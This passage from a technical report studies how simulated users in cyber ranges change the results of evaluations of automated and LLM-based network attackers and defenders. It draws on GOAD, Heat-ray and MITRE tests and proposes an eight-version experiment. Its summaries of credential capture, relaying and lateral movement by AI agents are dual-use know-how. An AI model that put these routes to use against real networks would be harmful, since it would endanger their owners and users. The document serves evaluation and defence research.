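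Dunagan and colleagues calculated the figure of 981 without considering the order of events. They assumed that people keep logging in to the same machines, so an attacker who arrives after one login will eventually see another. They also tried an assumption that favours the defender, in which credentials vanish immediately after each login and the attacker must already be on the machine to steal them. There were so many logins that an attacker starting from 100 random machines could still take over a median of more than 700 within a day and more than 1,000 within four days.

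They then used their system, Heat-ray, to propose changes to the organisation's permissions and login habits. Before the changes, 981 of 1,000 sampled machines could start a snowball that reached more than 1,000 others. The first round cut that number to 453, mainly by withdrawing administrative rights from security groups with thousands of members. In the simple model, this reduces *k*, the number of machines that each credential opens. Most changes from the third round on stopped powerful accounts from logging in where this was unnecessary, which reduces *p*. After ten rounds, the number had fallen to 41.

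Some of the most dangerous logins came from scripts that used highly privileged accounts to maintain many machines. Heat-ray identified 69 such cases in the first round and 55 in the second. A range that simulates only office staff would miss these logins. To be realistic, it also needs backup jobs and update scripts that use the accounts a real organisation would give them, even if that is poor security practice.

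The study covers one organisation nearly two decades ago, and many organisations have since restricted where administrators can log in. Its evidence that logins can connect a network is stronger than its evidence of how far an attacker would get today.

Hagberg and colleagues studied a different network, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Their data covers 708 million successful logins over nine months, by 11,362 users on 22,284 computers. They connected each user to every computer that user had logged in to, then measured the largest group of computers linked by shared users.

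Logins were very unevenly distributed. In one ten-hour working day, the median user logged in to four computers. About 9,000 of the 10,000 active computers had only one user, while a few had more than 1,000. Even ignoring administrator rights, a credential stolen from one of the busiest computers is likely to be more useful to an attacker than one stolen from a typical computer.

To see what would shrink the largest group, the researchers removed all but the *d* most recent credentials from each computer. In one experiment, they also limited each user to *d* computers. The largest group then had 26 computers when *d* was 3 and 1,476 when *d* was 5.

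A theorem about random networks explains the jump. Suppose *n* computers each hold *d* credentials drawn at random from *m* users. An attacker who arrives at a computer with one credential finds *d* − 1 others. Each user has credentials on *dn*/*m* computers on average, so the next step leads to about

*d*(*d* − 1)*n*/*m*

new computers. This plays the same role as *pk*. Below 1, all the linked groups stay small, while above 1, one group contains a substantial share of the network. Hagberg and colleagues took *n* as 1,000, counting only computers with more than one user, and *m* as 10,000. The expression is then 0.6 for *d* = 3, 1.2 for *d* = 4 and 2.0 for *d* = 5.

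But when they limited only the number of credentials per computer, which would be easier in practice, the largest group grew steadily as the limit rose, without the jump. A few users who log in almost everywhere kept the computers connected. Shrinking the group to less than a tenth of its original size would have required a limit of two credentials per computer. Models that use an average, including the *pk* model, can therefore underestimate how far an attacker could spread.

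An attacker can't use all of the Los Alamos links, because logging in to a file server doesn't give a user control of it. Heat-ray's graph is stricter because it requires administrative rights. It also includes machines that a user could have administered but did not log in to that week, which the Los Alamos graph omits.

The uneven pattern is probably more useful to a range builder than either headline figure. Kent and Liebrock found in *Differentiating User Authentication Graphs* that administrators' login patterns differ from those of ordinary users in both size and complexity. A range where every simulated employee logs in to four random machines a day could match the median at Los Alamos and still lack the few accounts that connect the whole network.

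### Game of Active Directory

Game of Active Directory (GOAD) is a free practice network that security testers use to learn attacks on Windows networks. Its employees are *Game of Thrones* characters, and it has five Windows servers in three linked domains. Orange Cyberdefense's *GOAD*, the project's documentation, warns that the network has so many deliberate weaknesses that anyone who treats it as a realistic challenge will find it too easy.

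GOAD has some background activity. In *GOADv2 pwning part4*, its creator, mayfly277, describes two scheduled scripts that simulate users. Every three minutes, a script running as Robb Stark tries to connect to the server "braavos" but misspells its name as "bravos". The lookup fails, so Robb's machine sends the query to other machines on the local network. The other script makes a similar request as Eddard Stark every five minutes.

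An attacker who answers these requests captures a login attempt from each user. The captured data can't be used directly as a password hash, but the attacker can try to guess the password from it. This works for Robb, whose password is weak. Eddard's password is too strong to guess, but he is a domain administrator, and an attacker who forwards his login attempt immediately can gain control of a server that doesn't check where logins come from. Forwarding works only while Eddard is trying to log in, so this route would not exist without the script.

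mayfly277 first says that the user with the weak password has no administrative rights, then calls Robb an administrator of one domain's main server. If the later description is right, one misspelled name and one weak password are enough to take over that domain.

Like the GHOSTS password file, the scripts expose a password as a side effect. A scheduled task on one server needs Robb's password, so Windows stores it there, and an attacker who controls the server can recover it. Real administrators also leave passwords in scheduled tasks, so this is less artificial than giving a sales clerk the password to the whole domain. But Robb's account is still exposed in two ways, through the activity the builder simulated and through the password stored to simulate it.

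Two scripts do not support every attack that depends on user activity. For one attack in the walk-through, mayfly277 notes that no bot plays the victim, so the person practising has to do it. An AI agent working alone on the same network would have nobody to log in as the victim and could easily miss the attack.

### AI agents on the practice network

Happe and Cito (2025), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, tested an AI agent on GOAD partly because of these scripted users. They argue that synthetic tests often leave out background activity, such as people using shared folders, that attackers wait for so they can capture credentials and move through a network.

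The agent started with a machine on the network, a list of possible usernames and no passwords. OpenAI's o1 model planned the attack, and GPT-4o chose and ran the commands. The agent took over one to three accounts in each of six two-hour runs, and five different accounts across all the runs. It also left an average of 6.5 promising leads unfinished per run.

Most of what the agent did needed no users. Happe and Cito sorted its tasks by technique. Among the ten most common techniques, 62 tasks involved guessing passwords, 43 searched for shared folders, and 26 sought Kerberos data from which to guess a password. Only 8 tasks tried to extract credentials stored by an operating system, and some of those credentials would have been there without a recent login.

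The agent sometimes answered other machines' name requests to capture login attempts, but this technique is not among the ten most common. Happe and Cito do not report how many of the five accounts depended on it. At least one did not, because it had a guessable password and a directory setting that let the agent obtain the data it needed. The agent also recognised another user's password in a script in a shared folder whenever it read the file.

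None of the runs used a stolen hash or ticket to log in elsewhere, although Happe and Cito had wanted background activity partly to make this attack possible. Removing GOAD's scripted users might therefore have made little difference to the results for these models, which date from 2024. It could hinder a stronger agent more, if that agent used the captured logins.

In a replication report with the same title, Happe and Cito (2026) extended the experiment to five model configurations, with six two-hour runs each. They recommend rebuilding GOAD after every run because the agents can damage it. Rebuilding also removes whatever earlier logins left in memory. The two scripts start again within minutes, but they restore only the opportunities they were written to create.

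### An opportunity every five minutes

Happe and Cito's software stopped any command after ten minutes, including those listening for login attempts. They chose the limit because GOAD's timed activity occurs at least every five minutes, so ten minutes of listening would always catch it. They acknowledge that a real network would need something better, such as a program that keeps listening and alerts the agent when something arrives.

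Real users are far less dependable. Suppose each of the office's twelve employees mistypes a server name once in a 40-hour week, at random. The table shows the chance that an attacker catches at least one request while listening.

| Source of the requests | Ten minutes | Two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Script that runs every five minutes | 100% | 100% |
| Random requests averaging one every five minutes | 86% | Almost 100% |
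| Twelve employees, each once a week | 5% | 45% |
| One employee, once a week | 0.4% | 5% |

Most of the script's advantage comes from how often it runs, and the rest from its regular timing. With the twelve employees, an agent that listened for ten minutes would nearly always catch nobody, while one that listened for two hours would have close to an even chance of catching someone. Both agents would catch Robb, so a test in GOAD wouldn't distinguish between them.

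NCC Group's observations suggest one reason the script may be more realistic than it appears. If outdated software on a real network sends out requests for missing machines all day, an attacker may not have to wait for a typing mistake. But those requests help only if the software then tries to log in with an account that is useful to the attacker.

The script's reliability helps in measuring skill, because when every attempt offers the same opportunity, a failure to exploit it can be attributed to the agent and ten attempts are easier to compare. But the result should not be read as the agent's chance of success in a real office. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of the runs in which it catches at least one request, however many it catches. It would then succeed in 80% of two-hour runs against the script, but in only about 36% against the twelve employees, even if it listened throughout.

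A script can also be too regular to believe. Robb makes the same spelling mistake 480 times a day, including at night, and never corrects it. An agent that noticed this might conclude that Robb is a program, or that the name is a trap.

Moving the lab to another host can remove the opportunity. Sunkavally (2025), in *How to Run NodeZero® vs. GOAD*, set up the network on Amazon's cloud service, where the protocols for asking neighbouring machines for a server's address are disabled. Robb could still misspell the server's name there, but an attacker would have no request to answer. Before comparing agents on two copies of a range, an evaluator should check that the simulated users create the same opportunities on both.

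## How everyday activity changes detection

Suppose an attacker steals Dana's credentials and uses them to log in to the file server from the sales clerk's workstation. On a quiet range, this may be the only remote login by an administrator all day. A rule that alerts on every such login would then catch the attacker without any false alarms.

In a working office, Dana, backup jobs and update scripts also log in to other machines. If they make 40 remote logins a day, the same rule raises 41 alerts, only one of them caused by the attacker. Checking them all at ten minutes each takes almost seven hours. The attacker's behavior hasn't changed, but it is now hidden by cover traffic, which is harmless activity that resembles an attack.

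The defender could use a narrower rule that raises an alert only when an account logs in from an unfamiliar machine. Dana, for example, usually reaches the file server from one workstation. If innocent logins from unfamiliar machines happen twice a day, the defender has three alerts to check, including the attacker's. But this rule misses an attacker who has taken over Dana's own workstation. It also needs a record of normal logins, which a quiet range can't provide because Dana has no usual workstation there.

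Background traffic hides an attacker only if the attacker's actions resemble it. Someone who tries thousands of passwords in an hour, for example, will stand out on almost any office network.

### What a false alert costs

False alerts take defenders' attention away from real ones. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related security alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026, and that 94.1% of them were noise and 5.8% genuine risks, or about 16 false alerts for each real one. Simulated users who only send mail and open documents would probably cause few such alerts.

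False alerts also cause downtime if the defender responds by blocking a program or disconnecting a machine. Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024* warns that wrongly blocking harmless activity can disrupt processes a business depends on. A quiet range has no work to disrupt, so a defender that disconnects everything suspicious can look excellent unless the evaluator also scores downtime.

### An attack with and without users

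Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm and the Swedish Defence Research Agency tested automated defenders on the same network with and without simulated users. Their paper, *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (September 2026), provides some of the most direct evidence available on how everyday activity affects detection.

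The network had 37 virtual machines, most running Windows. It imitated an organisation that tracks maintenance, buys spare parts and stores salary records. In the busy version, a simulated user on each workstation exchanged mail, opened files, visited internal websites and used remote desktop software on a schedule. Occasionally, a simulated administrator connected to other machines and ran commands on them, which an intruder might also do.

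The attacker was Lore, an automated tool that chooses its actions using learned models and fixed rules. In its "Guided" setting, Lore ignored machines that were not on the fastest route to the payroll server. In its "Exploratory" setting, it chose targets more randomly and had more actions available.

Every 30 seconds, the defender received any new alerts and could take one action. It could shut a machine down or cut it off from other parts of the network, but had no command to undo either. The researchers compared four automated policies:

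- *Heuristic* acted against any machine that an alert implicated.
- *Vejde* had learned by trial and error in a simulator where every alert was correct.
- *Vejde with noise* had trained in the same simulator with 1% false alerts and 1% missed ones.
- *NoOp* did nothing, which showed how much damage Lore caused when left alone.

Scores combined the damage from the attack with the disruption from the defence. For every 30 seconds, the defender lost 7 points for a workstation that Lore controlled, 5 for one that was shut down and 2.5 for one that was cut off. A defender that wrongly shut down one workstation at the start of a two-hour run therefore lost 5 × 240 = 1,200 points. Three such mistakes lost more points than letting the whole Guided attack run to completion.

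The researchers ran 134 two-hour episodes, about eight for each combination of defender, attacker setting and user activity. Before each episode, they restored the network from a snapshot and let it settle for half an hour. They also removed some unimportant machines at random, which made no significant difference to the results.

### Twice as many false alerts

Nyberg and colleagues measured false alerts by running the network with neither an attacker nor a defender, so any sign of an attack had to be false. They counted these signs by attack step, meaning one kind of hostile action against one part of the network, such as an attempt to exploit a flaw on the file server. The average probability of a false alert per attack step in each 30-second interval was 1.7% without users and 3.3% with them. Over the 240 intervals in an episode, that is about 4 false alerts per attack step, or 8 with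 users.

About half the false alerts therefore did not depend on users, because programs such as antivirus software and the mail server set them off. A range with no simulated users still has some harmless activity that can confuse a defender, if its software and monitoring are realistic.

The rates also depend on how the researchers interpreted the alerts. They linked most of the alerts they observed to an attack step, whatever the cause, because they preferred false alerts to missed attacks. A more selective system might have had fewer false alerts but missed more of Lore's actions. Different simulated users could also have produced very different rates, judging by the failed address lookups that ruined the Thales detector's results.

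The table shows average costs against the Guided attacker. Lower is better.

| Defender | Attack cost, no users | Attack cost, users | Defence cost, no users | Defence cost, users | Total, no users | Total, users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoOp | 2,904 | 2,883 | 0 | 0 | 2,904 | 2,883 |
| Heuristic | 931 | 1,479 | 3,790 | 8,046 | 4,721 | 9,525 |
| Vejde | 816 | 1,435 | 5,491 | 11,770 | 6,307 | 13,205 |
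| Vejde with noise | 1,673 | 1,655 | 1,541 | 4,157 | 3,214 | 5,812 |
| Three people | not tested | 2,141 | not tested | 815 | not tested | 2,956 |

With users present, the three active defenders' total costs rose by 80% to 109%, mostly from disruption that the defenders caused themselves. This disruption made up about nine-tenths of the extra cost for Heuristic and Vejde, and all of it for Vejde with noise.

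Lore also did more damage against two of the defenders, 59% more against Heuristic and 76% more against Vejde. Nyberg and colleagues suggest that Lore had more time to act while these defenders dealt with false alerts. That is plausible, since a defender that uses its one action on an uncompromised workstation doesn't interrupt Lore for another 30 seconds. Vejde with noise reacted to fewer alerts, and the damage it allowed stayed about the same.

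### The defender that did nothing

In the NoOp runs, which had no active defence, Lore did almost the same damage with users as without them (2,883 against 2,904 points in the Guided setting, and 10,875 against 11,020 in the Exploratory one). So the extra damage came from the users' activity misleading the defenders, not from any noticeable change in how easy the machines were to attack.

For several rounds, Lore was barely working, and the researchers credited the defenders with stopping it. They discovered the problem only when NoOp, which does nothing, defended equally well. After that, they started each day by running Lore with no defender to check that its attacks worked.

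Against the Guided attacker, NoOp led to less combined damage and disruption than any active automated defender, with or without users. This result depends on how the researchers weighed damage against disruption. Vejde with noise prevented about 1,230 points of damage both with and without users. Without users, it caused 1,541 points of disruption, so it would have been worth using if damage had counted 25% more. With users, it caused 4,157 points of disruption, and damage would have had to count about 3.4 times as much. Someone who tested only the quiet network could have thought this defender was nearly good enough to use.

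The four automated policies ranked in the same order with and without users, against both kinds of attacker. A quiet range would therefore have been enough to choose between them here, but not to estimate their costs.

### When the attacker makes noise too

Simulated users had less effect when Lore was in its Exploratory setting. Adding them raised the active defenders' total costs by only 5% to 14%, and for two of the defenders the change was not statistically significant. In this setting, Lore scanned the workstations and tried to connect to them. This set off many of the same alerts as the simulated users did, so the defenders were already overreacting even without users.

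Damage changed a lot despite the smaller change in total cost. Attack cost rose from 1,344 to 2,050 against Heuristic and from 918 to 1,815 against Vejde. It fell from 3,816 to 3,032 against Vejde with noise, but that defender's results varied too much between episodes for the fall to mean much.

Five people with experience in log analysis also defended the network, using the same two actions and a dashboard of alerts. Three faced the Guided attacker and two the Exploratory one. The two who faced Exploratory averaged a total cost of 2,875, while the best automated defender averaged 8,597. In the Guided setting, the people allowed more damage than Heuristic did but shut down and isolated far fewer uncompromised machines. Unlike the investigating agents in LEGION, they had no threat-intelligence feed built from the answer key.

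Five people are too few to compare precisely with the automated defenders. All five also worked on the busy network, so the experiment cannot show how much the simulated users hindered them.

### An attacker with little use for users

Lore's damage might have changed more if Lore had relied on stealing users' credentials. The researchers' model of the network covers two ways into a machine, exploiting a software flaw and guessing a password, and neither requires anyone to be logged in. An attacker who needed Dana's session would probably do better on the busy network than on the quiet one, even with no defender.

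The simulated administrator's remote logins may have left usable credentials behind, but the damage barely changed, which suggests that Lore gained little from them. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that users can distract a defender, but almost no evidence about how they affect credential theft.

At first, the simulated users could turn machines on, so they restarted ones that a defender had just shut down, as real employees might well do. Nyberg and colleagues disabled this ability, which made the busy network easier to defend.

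The machine Lore started from was supposed to send alerts like the others, but it had no monitoring software, and nobody noticed until the evaluation was over. The defenders could not see activity on it or shut it down, so Lore could keep scanning from there for the full two hours. The software was missing both with and without users, so its absence does not explain the difference between the two versions.

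### One per cent noise in a simulator

The defenders had trained in a simulator that tracks possible attack steps without running any real machines. *The MAL Simulator* (Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues, 2026) tests the same policies in that simulator, on a model of the same network. The simulator represents users only by a rate of false alerts. In the noisy condition, each observable attack step that had not happened had a 1% chance of producing a false alert, and each one that had happened had a 1% chance of going unseen. The paper's models had about 260 observable steps on average, so the defender received about three false alerts every turn.

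| Defender | Total cost, no noise | Total cost, 1% noise |
|---|---|---|
| NoOp | 81,009 | 81,336 |
| Heuristic | 6,147 | 61,653 |
| Vejde | 6,501 | 62,453 |
| Vejde with noise | 9,614 | 60,355 |

Compared with doing nothing, Heuristic reduced costs by 92% with perfect alerts but only 24% with noise. Its costs also varied much less between episodes, probably because it shut down or isolated most of the network whatever the attacker did.

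Noise also changed which defender did best. Vejde with noise was the worst of the three active defenders when alerts were perfect and the best when they were not, although its final lead was only about 2%.

These figures are not comparable with those from the real machines, because the simulated episodes were much longer. The noise also included missed attacks, so false alerts may not account for the whole increase. The simulator spread false alerts evenly across the network, but on the real machines the researchers found them concentrated in the part where the users worked. An even spread makes a defender that reacts to every alert look especially bad, because it soon has a reason to shut down every server.

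In another test, the researchers trained an attacker to reach its goals in as few steps as possible. It tended to exploit software flaws instead of guessing passwords, which left fewer steps for a defender to observe. All the defenders did worse against it, though Vejde with noise still had the lowest average cost. The researchers had not rewarded the attacker for hiding, but because it was efficient, the defenders had fewer real alerts to find among the false ones.

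### Harmless activity in tests of security products

MITRE runs regular tests in which security companies try to detect or block imitations of known attackers. WithSecure, one of the companies tested, says the rounds before 2024 took place in "zero-noise lab environments". A product could do well by alerting on almost everything, and some raised thousands of alerts in a single scenario.

In the 2024 round, MITRE added harmless activity and counted both false alerts and total alerts. One test combined an attack step, copying a group of files out of the network, with harmless remote desktop use and file downloads. Forrester's *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* points out that the same command can be normal for one user and hostile for another. The test was too short for products to learn what each user normally did, which probably disadvantaged products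 that rely on such learning.

Some products flagged a larger share of the harmless activity than of the attacks. In CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations*, William Booth, who ran the evaluations, said that some vendors detected 100% of the attacks but had a false-positive rate of 90%.

How bad that is depends on the amount of harmless activity. In a test with 50 hostile and 50 harmless actions, such a product would raise 95 alerts, 53% of them correct. In an office with 1,000 harmless actions for each hostile one, it would raise 900 false alerts for every real one. A range with only a little harmless activity can show that a product is indiscriminate, but it will greatly understate the work its false alerts create.

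The 2025 round went further, with a test in which every action was harmless. Products from three of the 11 participating companies, Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos, still blocked at least one action, according to Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*. MITRE dropped another test, about changes to the systems that verify users' identities, because the attack was too difficult to distinguish from legitimate administration.

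The number of alerts also varied widely in 2025. Some products raised hundreds in an attack scenario, while CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET raised only a handful, partly by combining related alerts into one case. Despite raising few alerts during the attacks, Cybereason blocked harmless activity in the separate test. MITRE (2025) says it adjusted the scoring to favour alerts with useful context and reduce the burden on security staff.

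The number of companies taking part fell from 19 in 2024 to 11 in 2025. In September 2026, several large vendors, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, joined a rival British testing programme (Poireault, 2026, *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*).

### AI defenders with nobody to inconvenience

Adding a defender can change an attacker's results far more than the simulated users changed Lore's. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (April 2026) reports that an attacking agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 achieved 41% to 100% of its objectives without opposition, but only 0% to 55% against AI defenders.

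That lower range leaves out some of the weaker defences. On a network of 30 machines, a defender protecting only one machine let the attacker capture 18 to 21 of the 30 hidden files, compared with 20 when there was no defender. On a corporate range of about 20 machines, a defender using a smaller model let the attacker take over 11, the same number as with no defender.

The researchers describe no simulated users on any of these ranges. The corporate range had 22 user accounts and three workstations, but there is no sign that anyone used them. On another range, the attacker sent 21 phishing emails without success, and the researchers cited "no user interaction" in explaining the failure.

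The lack of users also made some defences look better than they were. On the 30-machine network, the most successful defenders set firewalls that made every server unreachable, so the attacker captured nothing. Their instructions told them to keep services running, but the score counted only captured files. In an office, staff would have lost access to the mail and the price list within minutes. Under the Swedish scoring, this defence would have lost points for every server until the end of the episode.

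Simulated users would probably have hidden this attacker less well than a quieter one. It was instructed to work slowly and blend in with normal activity, but on one range it set off 4,157 alerts in 32 minutes. The researchers acknowledge that this noise probably made their defenders look better at detection than they would be against a stealthier attacker.

On the corporate range, the attacker's successful steps were much less conspicuous. Without a defender, it compromised 11 machines in just over four hours without exploiting any software flaws. It used default passwords, reused passwords and legitimate administration tools, so many of its logins could have looked like routine maintenance on a busy network.

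With a Claude Opus 4.6 defender on the same range, the attacker needed about 12 hours and took over six machines. The defender changed the administrators' passwords but left a default password on the monitoring system, which had logged the password-change commands. The attacker read the new password in that log. On a busy range, the log would also have held other administrators' everyday commands, but a simple search for "password" might still have found the right entry.

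## How to measure the difference between a quiet and a busy range

No study published in 2026 appears to have varied user activity while keeping the language-model attacker the same. Jiang and colleagues varied the number of idle machines, and *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* varied the defenders. Nyberg and colleagues added and removed users, but their automated attacker, Lore, had little use for users' credentials. *ATOBench* (2026) tests language-model attackers on matched pairs of targets, but the targets in each pair differ in whether their responses are deceptive.

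An experiment to fill this gap would give one AI agent the same prompt, budget and attack path on eight versions of a range.

### Eight versions of one office

In the twelve-person office, for example, the experimenter changes background assets, user activity and monitoring separately. The background assets are forty idle servers. The user activity consists of twelve simulated employees and the sessions, mail and documents they produce. The monitoring is a fixed rule that disconnects a machine from the network when that machine triggers certain alerts.

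Sensors record alerts in all eight versions, where the agent can't see them, so the monitoring factor determines only whether the alerts trigger a response. Human defenders would be more realistic than a fixed rule, but Sperisen and colleagues point out that such tests cost much more and depend on the defenders' skill. Every version contains the password in Handover/notes.txt, because otherwise the attack would be impossible in the versions without users.

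| Version | Extra machines | Users | Monitoring | Compare with | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | – | The quiet baseline |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | 1 | Idle machines |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | 1 | Users, when nothing responds to alerts |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | 2 | Users on a larger network |
| 5 | No | No | Yes | 1 | Monitoring without cover traffic |
| 6 | Yes | No | Yes | 5 | Idle machines under monitoring |
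| 7 | No | Yes | Yes | 5 | Users under monitoring |
| 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6 | Users on a larger, monitored network |

Comparing only versions 1 and 8 could be misleading. If users raised the success rate by 15 points and idle machines lowered it by 15, the two versions might score the same.

Some questions, such as whether users help to hide the attacker, require comparing four versions of the range. Suppose the agent succeeds in 60% of runs on version 1 (no users, no monitoring), 70% on version 3 (users, no monitoring), 30% on version 5 (no users, monitoring) and 55% on version 7 (users and monitoring). Users then raise the success rate by 10 percentage points without monitoring and by 25 points with it. The additional 15 points suggest that users help to hide the attacker, although users might also have opened a route that sets off fewer alerts.

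### What to record

The experimenter should define the outcomes before the first run:

- success, meaning that the agent opens the payroll folder within its budget
- the steps it reaches, such as finding the file server, obtaining a working credential and controlling the server
- the tokens used by the time it reaches each step
- the time taken to reach each step
- the alerts it sets off, separated from those set off by users
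- any route it uses that exists only because of users, such as a credential from Dana's session.

Measuring the last outcome requires recording where every credential came from. If the agent logs in as Dana, the log should show whether it used the planted password, a live session, a message from the clerk or a file belonging to the simulation software.

The analysis must include runs that never reach a given step. If the experimenter averages only the runs that reach it, the attacker can look faster than it really is on a busy range, because the slow runs hit their limit and were left out. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients outlive the trial, includes these runs by recording only that the time to reach the step exceeds the limit.

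Measuring only success can hide a large rise in effort. As the networks in RangeBench grew, tool calls rose by a larger proportion than success fell. The budget determines how much a rise in effort increases failure.

To see why, suppose the attack takes a median of 30 million tokens on the quiet range and 60 million on the busy one. Token use also varies between runs. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) reports that, with three runs per task, the cost of Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, had a standard deviation of 45% of its mean. If token use has the same spread and follows a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the success rates are as follows.

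| Budget (million tokens) | Quiet range | Busy range |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 88% | 34% |
| 100 | Over 99% | 88% |
| 200 | Almost 100% | Over 99% |

The busy range doubles the work in every row, but an evaluator who looked only at success would see almost no difference at the largest budget.

### How many runs it takes

Suppose the true success rate is 60% on one version and 50% on another. By convention, an experimenter accepts a 5% chance of declaring a difference where none exists, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). The number of runs needed on each version is then approximately

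*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

With these rates, that is 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01, or about 385.

With ten attempts on each version, as in AISI's tests, the chance of detecting the difference (the statistical power) is only about 7%. The version with the lower true success rate would score higher about a quarter of the time. Ten attempts can reliably distinguish a 50% success rate only from one close to 100%.

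The eight-version design needs 97 runs of each version, 776 in total, rather than 385 of each. Every run either has or lacks each of the three factors (users, extra machines and monitoring), so it counts toward all three comparisons, and each comparison has 388 runs on each side. These comparisons measure the average effect of each factor. Detecting a 10-point difference between two effects, such as the effect of users with and without monitoring, takes about four times as many runs.

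If every run used 100 million tokens at $1 per million, the 776 runs would cost about $78,000. If each run took eight hours, they would occupy one range for 259 days, or ten copies of it for 26 days. Cheaper models and shorter tasks make large numbers of runs feasible. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 runs by four models against the same target.

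The experimenter should also choose one main outcome in advance. Testing three factors on six outcomes takes 18 tests. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be 60%. The 400-run study used the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more tests.

### Matching runs and measuring steps

Matched pairs can reduce the number of runs needed. The agent attempts each attack path once with simulated users and once without, and the experimenter looks at the pairs whose outcomes differ. Pairing helps only if the experiment uses many paths that vary in difficulty. With only one path, every run already uses the same task, so pairing gains little.

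*Patch-to-PoC* (2026) shows how similar the results of two runs can be. An AI system tried to reproduce attacks on 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, in two rounds with identical settings. It succeeded in 56 cases in the first round and 52 in the second. Eleven cases succeeded only in the first round and seven only in the second, so 18 had different outcomes. If every case had been equally difficult, about 50 would have had different outcomes.

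Detecting a 10-point difference takes about 7.85 × (*q* − 0.01) / 0.01 pairs, where *q* is the share of pairs whose two outcomes differ.

| Pairs with different outcomes | Pairs needed | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 385 | 770 |
| 30% | 228 | 456 |
| 18% | 134 | 268 |

The last row is optimistic, because it takes its share from identical runs, and adding users would probably make more pairs differ.

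With eight versions, each path gives four pairs that differ only in whether users are present. Thirty-four paths would therefore give 136 pairs from 272 runs. That is enough if users have a similar effect on every path, but if they help the attacker greatly on some paths and hinder it on others, the experiment needs more paths. Jiang and colleagues' software can build attack paths automatically, but someone would still have to add a believable office around each one.

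Sample-size calculators can underestimate how many tasks a paired comparison needs. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives an example in which two models score 65% and 60% and their results have a correlation of 0.3. The comparison needs 1,028 paired tasks, but a common shortcut gives half that number because it counts the random variation of only one model. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) provides a formula for paired comparisons that also allows for several runs of each task.

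Measuring effort, such as the tokens an agent uses to reach a step, can reduce the number of runs needed even further. With the spread reported for Claude Code, detecting a 50% rise in tokens takes about 20 runs per condition, and detecting a 25% rise takes about 60. These figures assume that nearly every run reaches the step, so an early step is the best choice. Some agents may not reach even an early step that reliably. On RangeBench, Kimi K3 took control of the first machine in 74% of runs, the second in 64% and the third in 56%.

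Step counts also help show where in an attack the results from the quiet and busy ranges differ, but comparing later steps only among runs that passed the earlier ones can mislead. If the busy range stops weaker runs early, the remaining runs may do unusually well on the later steps.

### How repeatable a simulated office is

Two runs can differ even when the simulated users reuse the same random seed. Uetz, Hemminghaus and colleagues (2021) measured this variation in *Reproducible and Adaptable Log Data Generation for Sound Cybersecurity Experiments*, using SOCBED, a simulated company network small enough to run on a laptop. Simulated users on three Windows workstations browsed the web, exchanged mail and changed files. Each user had its own fixed seed, so it behaved differently from the others but followed the same plan in every run.

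The attack was a script of nine steps, from scanning a web server to starting a hidden program on a workstation. On each of two laptops, Uetz and colleagues ran it ten times with Windows' default logging and ten times with more detailed logging, for a total of 40 runs. Every run began from the same snapshots.

The main result was the same in every run. The detection software flagged four of the nine steps with default logging and six with detailed logging. The number of alerts varied for only two steps. Scanning and breaking into the web server set off about 124 alerts, with standard deviations between 0.5 and 1.6. Opening a malicious attachment set off an average of 5.7 alerts on one laptop and 5.9 on the other. Further runs confirmed this difference between the laptops, possibly because the network sensor missed slightly different shares of the packets.

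The background was less stable. With default logging, Windows recorded 138 types of event, and counts of some of the most common types varied considerably between runs. Uetz and colleagues discarded alerts that the attack had not caused, so their stable totals don't show that false alerts are equally repeatable.

An AI agent adds much more variation than a scripted attack. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 tasks. When they repeated the whole test ten times under the same settings, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the models to always choose the most likely next word did not remove the variation. Runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their text, and these small differences led to different strategies.

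In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) found that comparing two agents on three runs each put the weaker one ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that a reliable comparison would need roughly 39 to 113 runs per agent for the differences they observed. Their agents improved a program that predicts flight delays, so the figures do not transfer directly to attacks. They also warn that the company hosting a model can change its software or routing without notice. An experimenter should therefore run the eight versions in random order. If all the quiet versions ran in the first week, a change in the model could be mistaken for an effect of the simulated users.

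### Accidents that look like results

Simulated users can break the intended attack path. If Dana changes the planted password or a clerk deletes notes.txt, the busy range becomes harder for a reason that has little to do with ordinary office activity. The experimenter can block simulated users from changing anything the path depends on, while letting them change everything else.

Accounts can also lock by chance. A lockout that the agent causes by guessing passwords is part of the result, but one caused by a simulated clerk with an outdated password is a fault in the range. Running the same simulated day without the attacker can help tell the two apart. The experimenter should decide beforehand which faults justify repeating a run, and apply that rule whether the attack succeeded or failed.

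The user software may itself give the attacker a route, as the GHOSTS password file does. SOCBED's simulated users open every link and attachment they receive, so even a clumsy phishing message would succeed. The experimenter can install the user software on all eight versions and leave it idle on those without users, so that only the activity differs. Any stored passwords have to be removed first.

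A fast agent leaves the simulated users little time to act. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, an attacker on a 30-machine network with no defender captured its first hidden file after 22 minutes. The invented office worker would complete about ten actions in that time. Speeding up the users would make the office unrealistic, so every run should start with history and open sessions already in place. The experimenter should also record what the users did before the agent finished.

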